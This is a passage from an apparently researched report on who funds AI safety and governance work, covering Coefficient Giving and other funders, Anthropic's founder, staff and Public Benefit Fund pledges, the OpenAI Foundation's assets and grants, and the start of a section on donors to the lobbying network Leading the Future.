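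Newer corporate gifts are larger but fund the same kind of work. Nvidia has committed to provide five years of computing power, which it values at $250 million, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a £27 million alignment fund at the UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't publish how much each one contributed. None of these gifts supports a campaign for AI rules, and much of the research is useful to the companies that fund it.

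### How large is the field?

No official body adds up AI safety philanthropy. Manifund's figures, the most complete available, total about $566 million for 2025, and the forecasts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion.

| Funder | Tie to AI companies | 2025 | 2026, expected | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic and have since moved the stake to a nonprofit | $409m | $1bn | Technical research, security and training; an unknown amount of policy |
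| OpenAI Foundation | Owns 26% of OpenAI | None | $250m | Not yet published |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises many donors, most of them unnamed | $60m | $200m | AI safety generally |
| Macroscopic | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 under an earlier name | $30m | Up to $100m | Misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Takes no money from major AI companies or their employees | Not given | $100m | Safety and governance in Europe and Asia |
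| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn owns Anthropic shares; Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35m | $64m | Research, with a fifth to a third for policy |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | About $15m | $40m | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | Schmidt made his fortune at Google and invested in Anthropic | $10m | $20m | Technical research only |

Five smaller funders make up the rest. On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025, or 67% without the $85 million from a general fund for global catastrophic risks. If the forecasts hold, its share will fall to roughly 54% in 2026, even though its giving will more than double. Much of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June.

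The totals include some commitments, some recommendations and a few figures that are only a funder's own hopes. One of these hopes, Longview's $200 million, comes from a job advertisement that Longview has since taken down. The totals also count some money twice, because funders give to one another. In 2025, for example, Coefficient promised $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself. The totals leave out FLI, which gave $7.08 million in outside grants in 2025, and anything the donors chose not to publish.

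A long list of funders can also make the field look more diverse than it is. Moskovitz funds Coefficient, half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and part of Lightcone Commons. Tallinn also funds the last two. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of the research group FAR.AI, which raised more than $30 million in 2025. Having to satisfy three grant committees provides some diversity, but all three funders draw on money from people who invested in Anthropic's first large round.

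In October 2025, Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, published a post headed "AI safety and security need more funders". In it, Coefficient acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", Transformer reported. Donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied more than $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025, more than double the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in total that year, so about four fifths still came from Good Ventures. These figures cover all its causes, not only AI safety.

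AI safety and governance may soon be shorter of grantmakers than of money. Dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars to the field within several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for recruits to Coefficient's AI teams. A new hire there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If new donors rely on the same few advisers, many more funders could end up supporting much the same grantees.

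### Donors without an AI fortune

The largest alternative is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that launched in October 2025 with a plan to spend $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network lead it, and the other members include Ford, Mellon, Packard and Mozilla. Their wealth comes from insurance, cars, banking, eBay and other businesses that are not AI laboratories. Mozilla is a partial exception, because most of the wider organisation's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. The foundations' endowments presumably also hold some technology shares, as most large endowments do.

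Spread evenly, Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient gave in 2025. The two also fund different work. Humanity AI's five themes are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and its members worry more about who controls AI and who is harmed by it than about a system escaping human control. Some of that work is governance advocacy by any definition, but Humanity AI is not an obvious replacement for Coefficient for groups that want catastrophic-risk laws like California's and New York's.

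Two European funders support work closer to this subject. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026, over three to seven years, to work that includes international agreements on AI and ways to verify them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and bars gifts from major AI companies and their staff. Its published rule doesn't mention people who only own shares in those companies, which is the most common tie in this field. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, similarly doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended up to $2.2 million for it in 2026, all from Tallinn.

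### How much depends on AI companies doing well?

The funders in the table whose main donors have, or have had, a large stake in an AI company are Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences. Together they supplied about 86% of the 2025 total. If we accept that Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, no longer stand to profit from their Anthropic stake, and so exclude Coefficient, the share drops to 13%.

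I think the higher figure is too high as a measure of personal gain, and the lower one is too low as a measure of dependence.

If a donor has given shares to a nonprofit, any rise in their value benefits the nonprofit rather than the donor, and the nonprofit may spend the proceeds on AI safety. The 2026 forecasts have the same spread. Including the OpenAI Foundation, donors with AI stakes account for about 77% of the expected money, or about 22% without Moskovitz and Tuna's contribution.

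TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies being scrutinised. If those prices fell, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink, perhaps just when a failure had shown the need for it. The argument is more persuasive for future funding than for past funding. Most of Coefficient's grants have come from Facebook wealth, and Tallinn made his earlier gifts when his Anthropic shares could not yet be sold on a public market. Future donations would come mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI equity.

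Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that his organisation is an arm of the industry. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Semafor. He argued that philanthropy can build safeguards faster than governments can, and that the companies should not be left to regulate themselves. In October 2026 Coefficient adopted a rule for its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it and Good Ventures will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in the companies they might affect. This removes the financial interest in those investments, but Coefficient has not said whether the couple's older and probably far more valuable Anthropic stake will also go to the charity.

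## What have Anthropic's founders and staff pledged, and how much has reached AI governance?

Anthropic's shares could soon pay for more philanthropy than all of today's AI safety funders combined, but most of that money is still only promised. It would come from the founders' 80% pledge, the staff's matched gifts and the company's planned 5% Public Benefit Fund. Reporters often add these together, although the donors and terms differ.

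### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, where he argued for giving because of inequality. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reports that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help solve the problem. That argument supports gifts to poor families or displaced workers at least as well as gifts to AI policy groups. The founders have not promised any particular share to AI governance.

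The terms became clearer on 26 October, when Anthropic published its filing for a share offering. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that the company describes the pledges in the filing as voluntary and revocable and leaves the timing and recipients open. The founders may use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. A founder could therefore keep the pledge by moving the shares into a donor-advised fund, even without recommending any grants for twenty years.

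The filing also covers less than some press reports suggest. It refers to 80% of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic", while Fore and others wrote of 80% of their wealth. The difference matters because a pledge of equity does not clearly cover cash from shares that a founder sold earlier. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei sold shares in a sale that Anthropic arranged in April 2026 at $25.91 a share. It does not report how much the two sold or what they did with the money.

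### From $38 billion to $112 billion

Press estimates of the pledge's value roughly tripled between March and November 2026, although the founders did not increase their pledge. Each estimate is 80% of the value of the founders' combined stake.

| Date in 2026 | How the estimate values the stake | Founders' stake | 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes's figure of $3.7 billion for each founder | $25.9bn | $20.7bn |
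| March | 1.8% each of a company worth $380 billion | $47.9bn | $38.3bn |
| October | About 1.69 billion shares at the last private price, $58.90 | $99.3bn | $79.4bn |
| November | The same shares at the offering price, $83 | $140bn | $112bn |

Transformer published the March estimate as $37.8 billion because it rounded each founder's share down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven. The estimate was probably still a little high, since it relied on Forbes's guess at the founders' stakes. With the share count Anthropic disclosed in October, the pledge would have been worth about $35 billion at February's price.

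Almost all of the increase therefore comes from the share price, which rose from $25.91 in February to $58.90 in May and $83 at the offering in November. Each $1 change in the price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion. The founders have nearly equal holdings, from 241 million to 245 million shares each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei has the most, and his part of the pledge is worth about $16 billion at the offering price.

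### Staff pledges and the company match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation match. The company matches donated shares three to one for early employees and one to one for people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024.

If an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 gives a charity 100 shares, worth $8,300 at the offering price, the company adds 300 shares and the charity ends up with $33,200. For an engineer who joined in 2025, Anthropic adds only 100 shares, bringing the total to $16,600. The added shares are Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, and they generally turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share slightly reduces their portion of the company.

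Pledging also gives employees some power. Anthropic planned to give staff special Class E shares, which have no economic value but carry votes on a few matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company allocates them almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. On thezvi's reading, the founders and staff together can overrule the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's board. Some employees may therefore have pledged partly to gain a say in the company.

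Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add about $53 billion. On those figures, the company would give 2.3 shares for each share an employee gives, so roughly two thirds of the pledged shares would have to come from people whose pledges are matched three to one.

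Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, KSL reports. Employees could sell 10% on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

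According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, up to 1.6 billion shares become available in the first 76 days, which end in early February, but that window excludes the founders. The largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by mid-May at the latest. Smaller releases follow through the summer. A lack of large gifts this winter would therefore be weak evidence about anyone's intentions, though it would be harder to explain if it lasted through the end of 2027.

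### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, Anthropic itself announced that it would give the Public Benefit Fund nearly 850 million shares, worth about $71 billion at the offering price. That is less than 5% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation because the valuation also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half from the offering price, starting at $124.50 a share. These additions are at the board's discretion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*.

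Anthropic owns the fund outright, so moving shares into it benefits no one outside the company until the fund makes a grant. According to Business Today, Anthropic announced the fund without publishing detailed rules for running it, criteria for recipients or a timetable for payments.

Anthropic puts the total from all these promises at roughly 20% of its shares, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The figures above add up to nearly 18%: about 8% from the founders' pledge, 5% from the fund, a little over 3% from the reserved matching shares and perhaps 1.4% from the staff's own pledges. The founders' pledge is the largest part, and each of the seven founders can revoke theirs.

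UA.News describes $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers as the fund's first commitment. But Anthropic announced that money on 10 June, four months before it announced the fund, as Gamboa (2026) reported at the time in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. In October, Anthropic referred to the $200 million as already committed. The June and November reports describe the same sum, whichever part of Anthropic ends up paying it, so adding them together would count it twice.

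### What has been paid, and for what

The largest completed transfer came from the matching scheme. Staff donated shares to charity in August, and Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match them. In October it paid the match with about 28 million Class N shares, according to Protos. The employees' own gifts must have been worth between $0.7 billion, if Anthropic matched them all three-to-one, and $2 billion, if it matched them all one-to-one. Charities therefore received between $2.7 billion and $4 billion in total.

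Protos does not name the charities. The match alone is larger than the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026, and AI safety groups could hardly have received that much in a few months without anyone noticing. Most of the money is probably in donor-advised funds or has gone to other causes, such as global health.

The other gifts and commitments are much smaller, but the public knows more about their purpose.

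| Item | Donor | Amount | Status | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on AI's effects on jobs | Anthropic | $200m | Committed | AI adoption and community charity, unless recipients campaign for rules |
| Claude Corps | Anthropic | $150m | Committed | AI adoption and community charity |
| City of San Francisco | Anthropic | $50m | Paid | AI adoption and community charity |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40m | Paid | Governance and safety advocacy |
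| Public First super PAC | Dario Amodei | $1m | Paid | Governance and safety advocacy |
| Campaigns for four candidates who back AI rules | Staff | $401,250 by March 2026 | Paid | Governance and safety advocacy |
| Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children | At least one founder | Not known | Planned | Unrelated causes |

Claude Corps, named after Anthropic's chatbot, will place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits for a year to help them use AI. CodePath, a charity that helps low-income students into technology jobs, runs the programme. At least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free credits for Claude. The cash for 400 hosts totals $4 million, less than 3% of the budget, and Anthropic's commitment also covers the fellows' pay. StriveTogether, an education network in Cincinnati, will host two fellows and hopes they can standardise how its members in 27 states use AI. The programme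 may well help the charities, and it also trains a thousand young people and their host organisations to use Anthropic's product.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, told Gamboa that AI companies "can't be responsible for their own regulation" or for defining their own altruistic duties. DeVaan wants governments to regulate the companies more strictly and to do their own research on AI's harms, but Claude Corps doesn't work towards either aim.

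The $200 million is harder to classify as governance funding. Anthropic says it will begin by studying the problem and will support an economic framework for displaced workers. The company has paid for this kind of research before, on a much smaller scale. In 2025 it planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, or $2.5 million at most, according to *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025). Gamboa's report names no recipients of the new money, so it is too early to tell whether they will press for stronger oversight of AI.

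A little over $41 million in AI governance funding can be tied to Anthropic, its founders or its staff, and the company gave nearly all of it. That total is about a tenth of the $400 million that Anthropic has paid or committed for jobs, Claude Corps and San Francisco. Anthropic also contributed to the two pooled funds for technical safety research described earlier, but nobody has published its share of either.

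The founders' personal contribution is tiny. Amodei's $1 million is less than 0.001% of what the seven have pledged. The founders may have given more, since donor-advised funds can hide gifts to think tanks. The news about Trump Accounts came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not from a founder.

### How often do people keep such promises?

A natural comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched to persuade billionaires to give away most of their wealth. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Larry Ellison signed it. Fore notes that critics say most signers have not followed through yet. But signers may also give through their wills, so a living signer who has given little has not yet broken the promise. Counting only the signers who have already given away half would understate how many eventually will, though a low count would still be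 a fair warning to a charity that needs the money this decade.

People who study philanthropy are also cautious. Benjamin Soskis of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give little or nothing at first, partly because they are busy. Until recently, most waited until long after their companies had gone public. Zuckerberg and Dustin Moskovitz broke that pattern by starting to give around the time Facebook went public.

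Jaan Tallinn's pledge is a more encouraging example. His formula set an amount for each year, so anyone could check whether he had kept up. Anthropic's founders have set a percentage but no dates, so nobody could show that they were behind schedule.

The founders' personal histories are the best reason to expect more of them than of the average billionaire. Amodei was writing about his donations in 2010, and he and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed a separate public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which causes do the most good. None of them was rich then, so their interest in charity cannot have been a way to defend a fortune.

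The founders would also lose little control by giving their shares away. A company they jointly own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder has a say in how that company votes as long as they keep at least 2% of the shares they held at the IPO. They could therefore give away 98% and keep that say, whereas founders of other companies often lose votes with every share they donate.

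Transformer's article cites the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Charities lost grants his foundation had promised, and some had to return money they had received. Anthropic's fortune is more secure. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and a fall in its share price would shrink future gifts but would not force charities to repay past ones.

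The founders could still change their minds, despite their histories. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that such "value drift" has already happened to some leading figures in the movement, to which many of Anthropic's staff belong. Spending the money well is also difficult. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that deploying philanthropic money is "not an automatic step". A founder with $16 billion to give would need either a large staff or a willingness to hand very large sums to another organisation's staff.

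The staff pledges look more likely to be fulfilled than the founders'. Employees have already given away shares worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, before the flotation and before most of them could sell freely. If an early employee backs out, the charity also loses three company shares for each one withheld. Callahan expects the founders to pay eventually too, because he doubts they would find another use for the money, such as leaving a child $14 billion.

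Even if the founders gave all $112 billion, AI governance groups could get almost nothing. If 1% went to advocates of stronger rules, those groups would get $1.1 billion, about 27 times the $41 million traced so far. But donors who rely on GiveWell would mostly fund malaria nets and medicines. Among AI groups, Transformer expects those that test models, study alignment or design practical rules to benefit most, and those that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI, to get little.

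## What do the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI pay for?

Anthropic's founders still own the shares they have promised to give away, but the largest philanthropic fortune tied to OpenAI already belongs to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. No founder can take it back, though it is still unclear how quickly the foundation will spend it, and on what.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million a year later, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At the start of 2025 the nonprofit had about $14 million. That October, after negotiations with regulators, OpenAI finished a restructuring that turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation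 and received a stake of about 26% in the corporation.

In its first tax return since then, the foundation valued its OpenAI holdings at $167 billion as of 31 December 2025, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That consisted of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Their value has probably grown since. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding their own money, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026). At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $190 billion.

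The foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI but controls it through a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chairs both boards. Their membership is almost identical, so nearly all the people who oversee the company selling AI also oversee the charity that pays for protection against it. Other nonprofits have raised concerns about the foundation's independence and accountability, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

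### From pledge to payment

The largest figures are also the least certain.

| Sum | Announced | Purpose | Status | Share of $167bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25bn | October 2025 | Curing diseases and AI resilience | Pledge with no deadline | 15% |
| At least $1bn | March 2026 | Health, jobs, AI resilience and communities, within a year | Pledge, since followed by commitments | 0.6% |
| More than $130m | June 2026 | AI resilience | Grants close to commitment | 0.08% |
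| About $41m | 2025 tax return | Nearly all for community groups | Grants awarded in 2025 | 0.025% |

Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, calls the $25 billion a commitment, but it has no schedule or list of recipients. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to spend it. The money covers two programmes, and the foundation has not published how it will be divided between them. Counting the whole sum as AI safety funding would include a great deal of medical research.

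The $1 billion plan seems to be on schedule. TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to early December 2026. The brief attributes these figures to the tax return, but they can't have come from there because the return stops at the end of 2025. They may have come from the foundation itself.

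Health has received more than safety so far. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. With the resilience grants and about $60 million for community groups, the total is roughly $415 million. The rest of the billion must be in other programmes, such as the foundation's work on jobs, or in grants it has not announced.

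The foundation owned its new stake for only the last two months of 2025, so its spending in 2026 is a fairer test than the small 2025 figure. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their investment assets on charity each year, which would be $8.35 billion on assets of $167 billion. The foundation plans to spend less than an eighth of that.

However, the 5% rule does not apply to the foundation, because it is a public charity and public charities have no minimum payout. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why it still qualifies as one after the restructuring. The comparison shows how little the law requires of the foundation, not that it has broken a rule.

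Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that tax forms are a poor guide to whether OpenAI is fulfilling its mission. He considers it equally important whether its products serve humanity as the founders envisioned. That is a fair point about the mission, but the foundation's influence over ChatGPT doesn't fund safety groups.

### Why unlisted shares are hard to spend

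OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so to turn them into grants, the foundation has to find a private buyer, agree on a price and comply with any limits the company places on transfers. It also gives up any later growth in the value of the shares it sells. If it sold $1 billion of shares and the price then doubled, it would have given up $2 billion of future grants to make $1 billion of grants now.

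This explains only part of the delay. Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in the March round, so its shares had plenty of buyers. A $1 billion sale would have been less than 1% of that round, though raising more than $8 billion every year would be harder.

The foundation has also had few staff to make grants. In March it was still looking for an executive director. By August it was advertising for a "founding grantmaker" in AI model safety, in a job listing titled *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

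A stock market listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell OpenAI shares. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has not settled the timing. Inside Philanthropy (2026) called it unusual for a charity to steer a company through this process. The foundation's directors will have to weigh when to sell as well as what to fund. Heavy selling by the foundation, as the controlling shareholder, could lower the price for other shareholders.

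### Who gets the resilience money?

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, now runs the AI resilience programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* defines AI resilience as all the institutions and tools that society needs to limit AI's risks. The programme starts with four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people.

In June Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would announce them soon. In early November, none of the ten latest headlines on the foundation's news page was about these grants. OpenAI, the company, has separate programmes in the same areas, and their recipients are easier to find.

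| Area | Foundation grants with a known recipient | OpenAI's own support |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | SecureBio, $17.2m | A share of $1m for the Nuclear Threat Initiative; free use of a biology model |
| Cybersecurity | None found | $1bn in subsidised tools, training and support; $10m in credits |
| Model safety | None found for 2026; $1m to a safety fund and $950,000 to UC Berkeley in 2024 | $7.5m to The Alignment Project |
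| Young people | None found | €500,000 for groups in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |

SecureBio is a nonprofit that looks for new pathogens in sewage and nasal swabs. Its laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of checking for known diseases, so it could detect a previously unknown engineered virus. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* reports that the process now takes fourteen days from sample to result. The foundation's $17.2 million is meant to cut that to three days within a year and to extend the swab programme to three more cities.

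The grant is restricted and cannot be used by the SecureBio team that tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for their ability to help make biological weapons. If the grant is part of the $130 million, it accounts for about 13% of that total, and at least $113 million has no known recipient.

The two model safety grants date from before the restructuring, when the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in a year. The $1 million went to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). This was almost certainly OpenAI's contribution to the industry's joint AI Safety Fund, which the institute managed at first. If so, the nonprofit paid at least part of the company's share of an industry project.

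None of these recipients received money to campaign for AI rules. The closest is the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, advocates for legislation. Kindora, a website that lists funders, shows grants from OpenAI's nonprofit to the center in 2024 and 2025. Community groups received $40.5 million of the roughly $41 million the nonprofit gave in 2025, leaving at most about $1 million for the center and all other recipients.

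As a public charity, the foundation may legally do a limited amount of lobbying and support groups that lobby, which gives it more freedom than a private foundation would have. On the public evidence, though, it has spent nothing to support or oppose stronger AI rules.

### The People-First AI Fund

The foundation's best-documented programme has little to do with AI's dangers. The People-First AI Fund gives unrestricted grants to American nonprofits, many of which want to use AI in their work. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 groups. Another $9.5 million, mostly for health organisations, completed the fund's first $50 million, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). One of these organisations, Dollar For, helps patients get hospitals to forgive their bills.

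The foundation committed another $50 million for 2026 and opened applications on 15 June. On 1 October it named the recipients, 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., which will get an average of about $307,000. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes recipients in community services, the arts and local news. Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance in California is testing AI tools for taking on new clients. The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable. Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make records of the Hawaii legislature easier to search.

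Recipients don't have to use OpenAI's products, or any AI product, so the fund is more generous than a scheme that gives out a company's own software. A newsroom could spend its grant on investigating OpenAI. But the grants still count as spending on AI adoption and community charity, because neither the application process nor the foundation's three priorities favour groups that want stronger oversight of AI.

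### OpenAI's own grants, in cash and in credits

The company gives separately from the foundation, and it often gives products, such as API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models through other software), instead of money. A think tank could use $70,000 in cash to hire a researcher for part of a year, but it can use $70,000 in credits only to run OpenAI's models. The credits may also cost OpenAI much less than $70,000, because it pays only for the computing, and unused credits cost it almost nothing.

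In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to help water utilities, power grids, local governments and community banks defend themselves against cyberattacks. This is separate from the foundation's $1 billion and consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's tools, training and technical support, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. An older cybersecurity programme began as a $1 million grant scheme, but in February 2026 OpenAI refocused it on large-scale use of OpenAI's models, with $10 million in API credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

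Small utilities may need good security tools more than cash, so product gifts can be useful. The gifts also bring OpenAI new users, and outsiders can't tell what they cost the company.

OpenAI's largest cash gift for safety in 2026 was $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's £27 million fund for technical safety research. The gift is about a fifth of the fund. The institute chooses the projects, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the choice, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

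The company's policy grants are much smaller. In August it chose 14 projects from more than 400 applications and gave them $1 million between them, an average of about $71,000 for six months' work. They will also share up to $1 million in API credits, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). (Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* reported that each project could get that much, but OpenAI's own announcement gives it as the total for all of them.)

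Nine of the projects are mainly about the economy and public services. The Tax Foundation will study how to tax an economy with more AI in it, and the Abundance Institute will compare how states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres. Three others deal directly with dangerous AI:

- The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and when companies and governments should respond.
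- The Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries can legally share information about AI and biological risks.
- The Council on Strategic Risks will train national security officials in AI safety and governance.

This work could help governments write better rules, but none of the three grantees is being funded to campaign for them. If each received the average grant, the three would get about $214,000 in total.

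Including the €500,000 for youth groups, the company's cash gifts described here total about $9 million, compared with more than $1 billion in subsidised products and services. Some programmes cannot be divided into cash and in-kind support. For example, NextGenAI, a $50 million scheme for universities that OpenAI launched in 2025, combines research grants with computing power and API access.

### Is resilience a substitute for regulation?

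Zaremba defends the foundation's priorities by pointing to the history of fire and electricity. Both were dangerous when they were new, and societies made them safer with fire departments, insulated wires, independent testing and building codes. OpenAI's early team thought that whether AI benefited society would depend mainly on solving the technical problem of making it do what people intend. Zaremba still considers that work critical but now thinks it is not enough.

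The foundation chose areas where it sees large near-term risks and a chance to make an immediate difference. In cybersecurity, it expects to focus on organisations that can't afford strong defences, since big companies can pay for their own. In biosecurity, it prefers methods that work against any pathogen, because nobody knows which one an attacker would choose. It wants independent groups to test AI models because companies' internal safety work is not enough. For young people, it is starting with research because families and schools have little evidence to guide them.

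Critics say this list leaves out the most direct remedy, which is to delay or restrict the models themselves. Resilience work helps society cope with more powerful models, but it does not require OpenAI to hold any back. SecureBio's warning system, for instance, helps only after a pathogen has started to spread. OpenAI could instead stop building models that help people make pathogens, and support laws that hold its competitors to the same limit. Critics also suspect that OpenAI could cite the grants when legislators ask what it is doing about these risks, which would weaken the pressure for binding rules. OpenAI's lobbying, its subpoenas to nonprofits and Greg Brockman's political giving add to the suspicion.

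Zaremba's examples of building codes and electrical codes support the critics on one point, since those codes made cities safer largely because governments enforced them. Zaremba's essay calls for standards, research and public infrastructure, but not for any AI law, and the OpenAI Foundation's website describes the programme as "practical technical solutions".

The grants could be useful even if the critics are right. If OpenAI stopped building models, another developer could still release one that helps someone make a virus, and detecting the virus faster would be valuable whoever built the model. Some of the planned work could also make regulation more practical. For example, the audits that Illinois will soon require need qualified auditors and agreed tests. The foundation plans to use its model safety programme to fund independent testing and "new and stronger industry standards", which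 a legislature could later make compulsory. The programme's first grantmaker will recommend projects, but the foundation's board will decide which to fund, and nearly all of the board's members also oversee OpenAI.

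## Who pays for the campaigns for lighter AI regulation?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given $25 million to Leading the Future, the largest political network that campaigns for lighter AI rules. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, has given twice as much. The Brockmans and a16z account for almost all the money from donors named in the network's filings. The OpenAI Foundation has not taken part in the fight over AI laws.

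### Leading the Future

The network launched on 25 August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. Its first backers were a16z, Brockman, Perplexity and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Federal records now show only one large gift made by launch day, $25 million from a16z on 22 August, and the rest of the money had been promised but not yet given.

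The organisers copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which with its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races. Fairshake spent heavily against a few prominent critics, supported friendly candidates in both parties and ran advertisements that rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, focusing instead on issues voters cared about. It spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat who then lost California's Senate primary, and $40 million helping a Republican defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who led the Senate Banking Committee.

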